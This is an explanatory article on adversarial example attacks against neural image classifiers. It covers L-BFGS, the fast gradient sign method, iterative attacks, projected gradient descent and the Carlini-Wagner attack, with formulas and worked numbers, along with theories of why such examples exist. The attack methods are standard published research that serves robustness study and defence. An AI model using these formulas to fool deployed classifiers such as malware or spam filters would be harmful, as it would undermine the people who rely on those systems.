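# Adversarial example attacks on neural networks: fast gradient sign, saliency-map and universal perturbations, and the defences against them

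## What an adversarial example is and how an attack is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-studied cases are images. For example, an altered picture of a vehicle can look unchanged to a person, while a neural network labels it an ostrich. Adversarial examples also exist for speech recognisers, spam filters and malware detectors. An attack is a method for making adversarial examples, and a defence is a method for resisting them.

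*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that few defences had survived attackers who knew how the defences worked. It also explains why the subject matters to people who expect no attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but a deliberate search may find it.

### From pixels to a label

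An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour one. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and the last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

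pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Users read the softmax outputs as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest one. For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and ship might produce the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a picture of a cat. The softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat". If someone alters the picture so that the logits become 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, and the label changes to "dog".

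Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The cross-entropy is 0.41 for the original cat picture and 0.90 for the altered one. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

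An attacker can keep the network's weights fixed and use backpropagation, as in training, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per pixel value. If the number is +3 for some pixel, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the early attacks as methods that use the gradients of training to update the image instead of the network.

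Most of the experiments use one of three public datasets. MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. The version of ImageNet that most papers use holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with a validation set of 50,000 images.

### The discovery of 2013

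Researchers had studied how to evade spam filters and other simple classifiers since at least 2004. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that deep networks, which had just become the best method of recognising images, misclassified images after changes too small for a person to see.

They treated the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label t, find the image x′ closest to x that the network labels t, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. The condition "the network labels it t" is either true or false, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with the loss for the label t, which falls smoothly as the probability of t rises. In the form in which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate it, the problem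 is to minimise

c · ‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′, t)

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. A large c keeps x′ close to the original but may leave it with its old label, while a small c gets x′ to the label t but may move it further than necessary. No one knows the right c in advance, so the attacker solves the problem for a series of values and keeps the closest x′ that has the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues solved each of these minimisations with L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a standard algorithm that chooses its steps by estimating a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The attack is named after the algorithm.

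The attack worked on AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and made it label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". On MNIST, the team compared its computed changes with random noise. The network still classified about half the digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it misclassified every digit altered by the much smaller computed changes. So the direction of the change caused the errors, not its size. The altered images also often fooled networks that had a different architecture or were trained on different images, an effect now called transfer.

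Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, a paper that presents a quicker way to find very small perturbations, judged the L-BFGS attack too slow for large datasets. On a 2015 laptop, they found that L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per image for a small MNIST network, against 20 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method, and more than 50 seconds against 180 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 network. At these speeds, one pass over the MNIST training set takes more than 66 hours with L-BFGS and 20 minutes with the fast gradient sign method. Speed also mattered for defence, because an obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples, which requires generating new ones throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, said this had been tried so little partly because L-BFGS required so much computation.

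### How large is a small change?

"Altered slightly" needs a number. Papers get one by applying a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers, to the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. Three norms are in common use:

- The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, whatever the size of the change.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares and take the root.
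- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose an attacker changes only four pixels of a greyscale image, by +4, −2, +2 and −1.

| Norm | Calculation | Size on the 0–255 scale | Size on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | four values changed | 4 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) | 5 | 5/255 ≈ 0.020 |
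| ℓ∞ | largest change | 4 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

The last column is there because most networks receive pixel values that have been divided by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1. On this scale, 8/255 (about 0.031) means eight of the 255 steps between black and white, and 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Some papers keep the original scale. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allows an ℓ∞ change of 10, which is 10/255 in the other notation. Papers also count ℓ0 changes differently. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel, which consists of three values, as one change if any of the three differs, while other papers count each value separately.

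A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in one of these norms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets the budgets that much of the field now uses. For ℓ∞, they are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For ℓ2, the budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

Budgets in different norms allow very different changes to an image. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three norms on the 0–1 scale, which is the smallest possible change under ℓ0 but the largest possible under ℓ∞. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is within the usual ℓ∞ budget, but the shift has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. An attack's success rate under one norm is therefore a poor guide to its success rate under another.

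None of the three norms matches human perception. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a viewer but can produce a large perturbation in every norm. Visual similarity is irrelevant to an attacker trying to evade a malware detector, who only needs the program to still do its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits represent real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A model that passes may still fail against such an attacker, so passing is only a minimum requirement for robustness.

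### What the attacker knows and wants

The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker that a defence is tested under. The other parts are the attacker's knowledge and goals.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither. Papernot and colleagues rank the degrees of black-box access. Some attackers can train their own model on similar data and hope that examples that fool it also fool the target. Others can send the target model inputs of their choice and observe the outputs, and the weakest can only collect existing pairs of inputs and outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that different papers use the same word for different degrees of access. Tests of defences normally assume white-box access. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system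 should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but the converse is false.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen beforehand. The distinction matters most on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are similar. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack can succeed by swapping the two, which is easy and fairly harmless, whereas making a network label a dog as an aeroplane is harder. Targeted results also depend on which target is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

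### Measures of success

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, is 90%. An untargeted attack within a fixed budget then makes the classifier mislabel 60 of those 90.

The success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, here 60 out of 90, or 67%. It excludes the ten images that the classifier misclassified before the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers include such images. Counting them as successes here would raise the rate to 70% without any improvement in the attack.

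Accuracy under this attack is 30%, because 30 of the 100 images still get the right label. When the attack is the strongest anyone has tried within the budget, papers report this number as the model's robust accuracy.

Work on universal perturbations uses a different measure, the fooling ratio, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define as the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The ratio does not depend on the correct label, so it includes any image whose label changes from wrong to right. If the 60 successes came from one fixed pattern, and the same pattern changed the label of five of the ten images that were already wrong, the fooling ratio would be 65%.

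These percentages mean little without the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Other attacks, such as L-BFGS, have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that works. They nearly always succeed, so the average or median size of the perturbation is more informative than the success rate.

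### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of images that a model labels correctly and continues to label correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Papers report a less strict number, because no one can try every perturbation. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast on every large network.

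An attack tries only a few of the permitted perturbations, so an image that survives it may still be vulnerable to another. In the example above, a better attack might break ten of the 30 surviving images and lower the measured robust accuracy to 20%. Further attacks cannot raise the figure, because one successful perturbation is enough to prove that an image is vulnerable. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most the measured one. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, and such proofs often understate a model's robustness by a wide margin.

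The gap between the two values is small for ordinary networks, because attacks bring both close to zero almost immediately. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three gradient steps per image to fool an undefended ImageNet network at 4/255. On defended networks, some images fool the network only after thousands of steps, so testers who stop early overstate robust accuracy, as has often happened. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a re-test of more than 50 models from 35 published defences with one fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, where it was within 0.03% of the original figure. The re-test found this even though none of the four attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with full knowledge of the defence.

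### Three attacks, three questions

L-BFGS searches for the closest image that the network gives a chosen wrong label, and the search is long. The attacks that followed between 2014 and 2016 had different goals. The Fast Gradient Sign Method of Goodfellow and colleagues lets every pixel change by at most ε, an ℓ∞ budget, and uses a single gradient to choose the direction for each pixel that should raise the loss most. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues tries to obtain a chosen label by changing as few pixels as possible, each by as much as necessary, so it measures the perturbation in ℓ0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for one small pattern, computed once rather than fitted to each image, that would change a network's label on most images it was added to.

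## The Fast Gradient Sign Method: one small step on every pixel

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes one gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, ε, according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, in a paper whose main purpose was to explain why adversarial examples exist. The formula is

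x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J(x, y) is the loss for the image x with the correct label y, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that loss with respect to x. The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged.

### Deriving the formula

The attacker wants the perturbation η that raises the loss most, while no pixel value changes by more than ε. This is hard to solve exactly, because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of its input. FGSM replaces the loss with its straight-line approximation around x:

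J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g is the gradient at x and n is the number of pixel values. J(x, y) is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. The ℓ∞ limit lets each ηᵢ take any value from −ε to +ε independently of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice for ηᵢ is +ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative, which makes the term equal to ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore ε · sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.

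Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients +3, −0.5 and +0.02, and ε is 0.01. FGSM changes the pixels by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, for a predicted rise in loss of 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.0002 = 0.0352. The third pixel contributes almost nothing, but FGSM still changes it by the full 0.01 because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, with most of the change on the first pixel. The sign function therefore comes from the choice of norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the predicted rise is ε times the size of the gradient, measured by the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack and by Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attack.

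To aim for a chosen wrong label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y, which reverses the sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) often set t to the class that the network gives the lowest probability on the original image.

Either formula can produce impossible pixel values. A white pixel has the value 1, and adding 0.03 gives 1.03, which no ordinary image file can store. The attacker therefore clips the result, replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. The derivation still holds, because clipping can only shorten each pixel's permitted interval, and a linear term is still largest at one end of it.

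The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. It does not check whether the predicted label has changed, so the output is only a candidate adversarial example.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that these examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Other early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

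Take a model that computes one score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker adds ε · sign(w), each term rises by ε times the size of its weight, and the score rises by

ε · m · n

where m is the mean size of the weights. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and every weight of size 0.05, each value contributes about 0.0016, and the aligned changes add up to about 4.8. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, every pixel moves just as far, but most contributions cancel and the typical change is 0.0016 × √3,072, or about 0.09. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the original score is 2, giving a probability of 88%. Random changes typically leave the probability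 between 87% and 89%, while subtracting the aligned change from the score cuts it to 6%. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that networks tolerated heavy noise but failed on much smaller computed changes.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers make many of their parts nearly linear because such parts are easier to train. The common rectified linear unit, for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network made of these units is piecewise linear, so in some region around each image every logit is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. To see how far this linearity extends, Goodfellow and colleagues took an MNIST image of a 4 and moved it step by step along the FGSM direction. The ten logits changed in conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This suggests that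 adversarial examples fill broad regions, which an attacker can reach by moving far enough in roughly the right direction.

The explanation may also account for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. The team made FGSM images on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and tested them on two other MNIST models. One was a softmax classifier with a single layer of weighted sums. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre and is much less linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time.

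The RBF network was also less confident when fooled. FGSM at ε = 0.25 gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence on the mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, it was a poor classifier. The team tried to build deeper models that resisted the attack in the same way, but could not get the training error down.

### Why the method is exact for logistic regression

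For a logistic regression with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is

J = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

where b is a constant. The loss depends on the image only through the quantity y(w·x + b), the margin, and it rises whenever the margin falls. Raising the loss as much as possible is therefore the same problem as lowering the margin as much as possible. The margin is a linear function of the pixels, so its straight-line approximation has no error. The best perturbation is −εy · sign(w), which is exactly what FGSM produces, and it lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget does more damage, if one ignores the clipping, and clipping each pixel gives the best perturbation when one does not.

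Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case on the 3s and 7s of MNIST. Their logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. Because the weights are the same for every image, the attack used one fixed pattern for all the 3s and its negative for all the 7s.

With more than two classes, the method is no longer exact even for a single-layer model. Each class has its own weights, and usually no single perturbation aligns with all of them.

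### The results of 2014

The other experiments of 2014 used all ten classes of each dataset.

| Data | Model | ε | Error rate after FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These error rates cover all test images, including the few that the model mislabelled before the attack. Using an ensemble of twelve maxout networks hardly helped. It still mislabelled 91.1% of MNIST digits when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble.

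An ε of 0.25 is large, about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white and eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their ImageNet experiments to 16 steps or fewer, because viewers see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Goodfellow and colleagues justified 0.25 by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. The attack can turn black into dark grey and white into light grey, but people can still read the digits easily.

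A very simple program can recover almost the whole original MNIST image by rounding every pixel to black or white. This works because a change of at most 0.25 leaves a pixel that was 0 below 0.5 and a pixel that was 1 above it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that this rounding makes MNIST models about as robust as training on adversarial examples does. Rounding doesn't work for photographs, because their intermediate shades carry information. The MNIST figures therefore show that networks failed where an obvious solution existed, but they reveal little about imperceptible changes to photographs.

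The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is harder to judge because the team had rescaled the images so that the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The budget is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation and does not convert directly into steps out of 255. Their clearest example of an invisible change came from ImageNet, where FGSM changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with an ε of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

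### Is linearity the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised several objections to the linear explanation. One is that although the change in the score grows with the number of pixels, n, the score itself grows at the same rate if the weights keep their size, so the ratio of the two stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that puts a flat boundary as far as it can from both classes, at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

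Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the same step of the argument but reached a different result. Before training, the weights of a layer with n inputs are usually about 1/√n in size, which keeps the layer's output on the same scale as n changes. The aligned change is then about ε√n instead of growing in proportion to n. With ε = 8/255, that is 1.7 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 13.9 for one of 256 by 256. They made CIFAR-10 images in several sizes from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it.

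The two experiments are compatible if the weights behaved differently in each. When neighbouring pixels repeat the same information, a linear classifier can give each one a smaller weight, so that ε · m · n stays constant. The weights of the convolutional networks evidently did not shrink that fast. So high dimension makes a model vulnerable only if training leaves the weights large enough.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Both classes consist of 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey to change the model's label, and at that point a person would begin to change the label too. The model is linear and has thousands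 of inputs, so those two properties are not enough to produce adversarial examples. The distance between the classes in the direction of the weights also matters.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between the classes tilts. Images of real things occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate two classes correctly where it cuts through the sheet and yet lie almost flat against it, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Ordinary test images do not reveal the tilt, because they hardly vary in the direction that leads off the sheet. In one calculation, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but brings the boundary to about a sixth of its former distance from a typical point. Tanay and Griffin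 blamed strong tilting on overfitting, in which the classifier uses accidental details of its training images. They showed that the tilt grew when they weakened regularisation, the penalty that training places on large weights.

Their analysis covers only linear classifiers, and they concede that it simplifies real data and the decision boundaries of deep networks. Unlike ε · m · n, however, it gives a reason why a model would put weight on directions that people do not notice.

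The straight-line approximation is well supported for small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks by different methods and attacked them with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. They concluded that large gradients are the main immediate cause of vulnerability. This conclusion doesn't explain why training produces large gradients.

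### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that the large gradients point to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, two definitions follow:

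- A feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it is correlated with the correct label.
- A feature is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget for every image.

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the feature with a small change to the image. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not favour the features that people use.

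To test the idea, the team took each CIFAR-10 training image and picked a wrong class at random. They altered the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network gave it that class, and stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like the original pictures with random labels. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% of them right, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for ordinary training.

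In a second, harsher version, the wrong label was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that relied on what people can see would learn to call cats deer and would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% of them right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

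Overfitting does not easily explain these results. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of one network's training, a new network could not learn from them how to classify new images. The results also suggest another reason that adversarial examples transfer: separate networks trained on the same kind of data will learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues reject linearity as a full explanation, noting that some adversarial examples do not fit the linear approximation and that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust. The two accounts can still be combined, with non-robust features explaining why a network gives weight to directions invisible to people and ε · m · n explaining how small changes along many of them add up.

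Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation alters a real feature of the data, the copies' outputs should change too. If they hardly change, the perturbation depends on a quirk of one network, which the team calls an adversarial bug. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a 100-step method and counted a successful example as a bug when the copies' outputs moved by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes. Bugs made up 64.3% of the successful examples at ε = 1/255 but only 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255, where non-robust features dominate. The bugs lay where the loss was sharply curved, so the linear explanation does not cover them.

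Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, a 2021 paper, argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns peculiar to the dataset.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call the origin of adversarial examples mysterious and propose a geometric explanation. They adjusted random noise until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a given class with over 90% confidence, and repeated this many times to map the region the network assigns to that class. The region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in about 20 or fewer. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks,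 those with smaller regions were more robust. This correlation describes the geometry of the problem more than it explains how training creates the problem.

### Where a single step fails

FGSM measures the gradient at the original image and then moves the full distance ε. If the loss curves along the way, the gradient predicts the change in loss poorly. Suppose that changing one pixel by η changes the loss by 2η − 100η². The gradient at the start is +2, so FGSM brightens the pixel. The loss peaks at η = 0.01 and then falls. With ε = 0.03, the attack overshoots the peak and ends with a loss 0.03 lower than at the start, although a change of 0.01 would have raised it.

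The same overshooting occurs in real networks. Kurakin and colleagues used one step towards the least likely class to attack an undefended Inception v3 network, which labelled 78.4% of ImageNet validation images correctly. They measured ε on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| ε | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

This attack did worse at ε = 16 than at ε = 8 because it always uses the whole budget. A perfect attack would do at least as well at 16, since every perturbation allowed at 8 is also allowed there. The untargeted version behaved similarly, with error rates between 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reports that accuracy approached zero only as ε rose to 128, and attributes this to changes so large that people cannot recognise the image either. Repeated small steps worked far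 better, reducing accuracy to 0.7% at ε = 16.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the curvature more directly, on an undefended Inception v3 with a budget of 16/256. On average, one step reached only 19% of the highest loss that a multi-step attack found. The two perturbations were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.13. When they used half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose from 69.6% to 80.0%, even though the random step used no information about the network. They inferred that the loss is especially uneven close to the original image, so a gradient measured a short distance away is a better guide. Two gradient steps raised the error rate to 86.3%.

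The curvature of the loss varies between networks, and a defence can change it. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, a 2018 paper, finds that the loss of ordinary networks curves strongly in some directions and that training on adversarial examples flattens it. After such training, simple attacks work nearly as well as elaborate ones, though both succeed less often. FGSM can therefore be close to the best available attack on one model and much weaker than the best on another, and a model's error rate under FGSM alone does not show how large the gap is.

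Targeted attacks are harder still, because the logit of the target class has to overtake all the others. With only one step, the attacker cannot correct course if a third class's logit rises faster. The accuracies in the table above do not measure how often targeted attacks succeed, because any wrong label lowers accuracy, whether or not it is the target.

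## Repeating the gradient step: iterative attacks and the standard test of robustness

FGSM often fails on curved losses because it uses one gradient for the whole distance ε. An iterative attack takes a short step, computes a new gradient at the altered image, and steps again. Each step takes about as much computation as FGSM, so a 100-step attack takes about 100 times as much.

### The basic iterative method

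Kurakin and colleagues introduced the simplest version in 2016, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. The attacker starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. Clip moves each pixel to the nearest value that is both valid and within ε of the original. If ε is 8 on the 0–255 scale and a pixel started at 100, Clip turns 109 into 108. If the pixel started at 250, Clip turns 257 into 255.

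The team used α = 1 and set the number of steps to ε + 4 or 1.25ε, whichever was smaller. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient for the target label, as in FGSM.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and changing them by a and b steps out of 255 changes the loss, in hundredths, by

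7a − a² + 0.5b

The budget is ε = 8. At the original image the gradient is positive for both pixels, so FGSM adds 8 to each. The loss changes by 56 − 64 + 4 = −4, which means that the attack has made the network slightly better. With α = 3, the basic iterative method proceeds as follows:

| Step | Gradient for a and b | a and b after the step | a and b after Clip | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
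| 1 | +7, +0.5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 13.5 |
| 2 | +1, +0.5 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 9 |
| 3 | −5, +0.5 | 3, 9 | 3, 8 | 16 |

The second step overshoots, because the best value of a is 3.5. The gradient for a then turns negative, and the third step brings a back to 3. The resulting increase of 16 is close to 16.25, the largest the budget allows. A fourth step would move a to 6 again and reduce the increase to 10, so the attacker should keep the best image found, which may not be the last.

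### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same update but started from a random point within the budget, and called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD). Projection moves a point to the nearest permitted one, as Clip does for an ℓ∞ budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

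A random start avoids relying on the gradient at the original image, which can be misleading. It also lets the attacker restart from several points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD. Twenty 40-step runs reduced it to 90.4%, and twenty 100-step runs to 89.3%. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

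A gradient method can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss though the loss is higher elsewhere. To test how much this matters, the team ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, typically about as far apart as two random points within the budget, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD, and so a network that withstood PGD would withstand all such attacks.

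Later tests of their own models mostly support the conjecture. The stronger AutoAttack, described below, lowered the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, and the MNIST model's from 89.6% to 88.5%. PGD failed badly on other defences, often because of the loss it was maximising.

### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner returned in 2016 to the older problem of finding the closest image that the network gives a chosen label t. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

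‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

The first term is the squared distance from the original. The second is a logit margin, which measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit. With κ = 0, the setting they used, f is zero once the target's logit matches the largest other logit. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by κ, which produces more confident misclassifications.

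Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, meaning that they carry part of the previous step over into the next one. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and let the optimiser change w. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives mid-grey and w = 2 gives 0.98.

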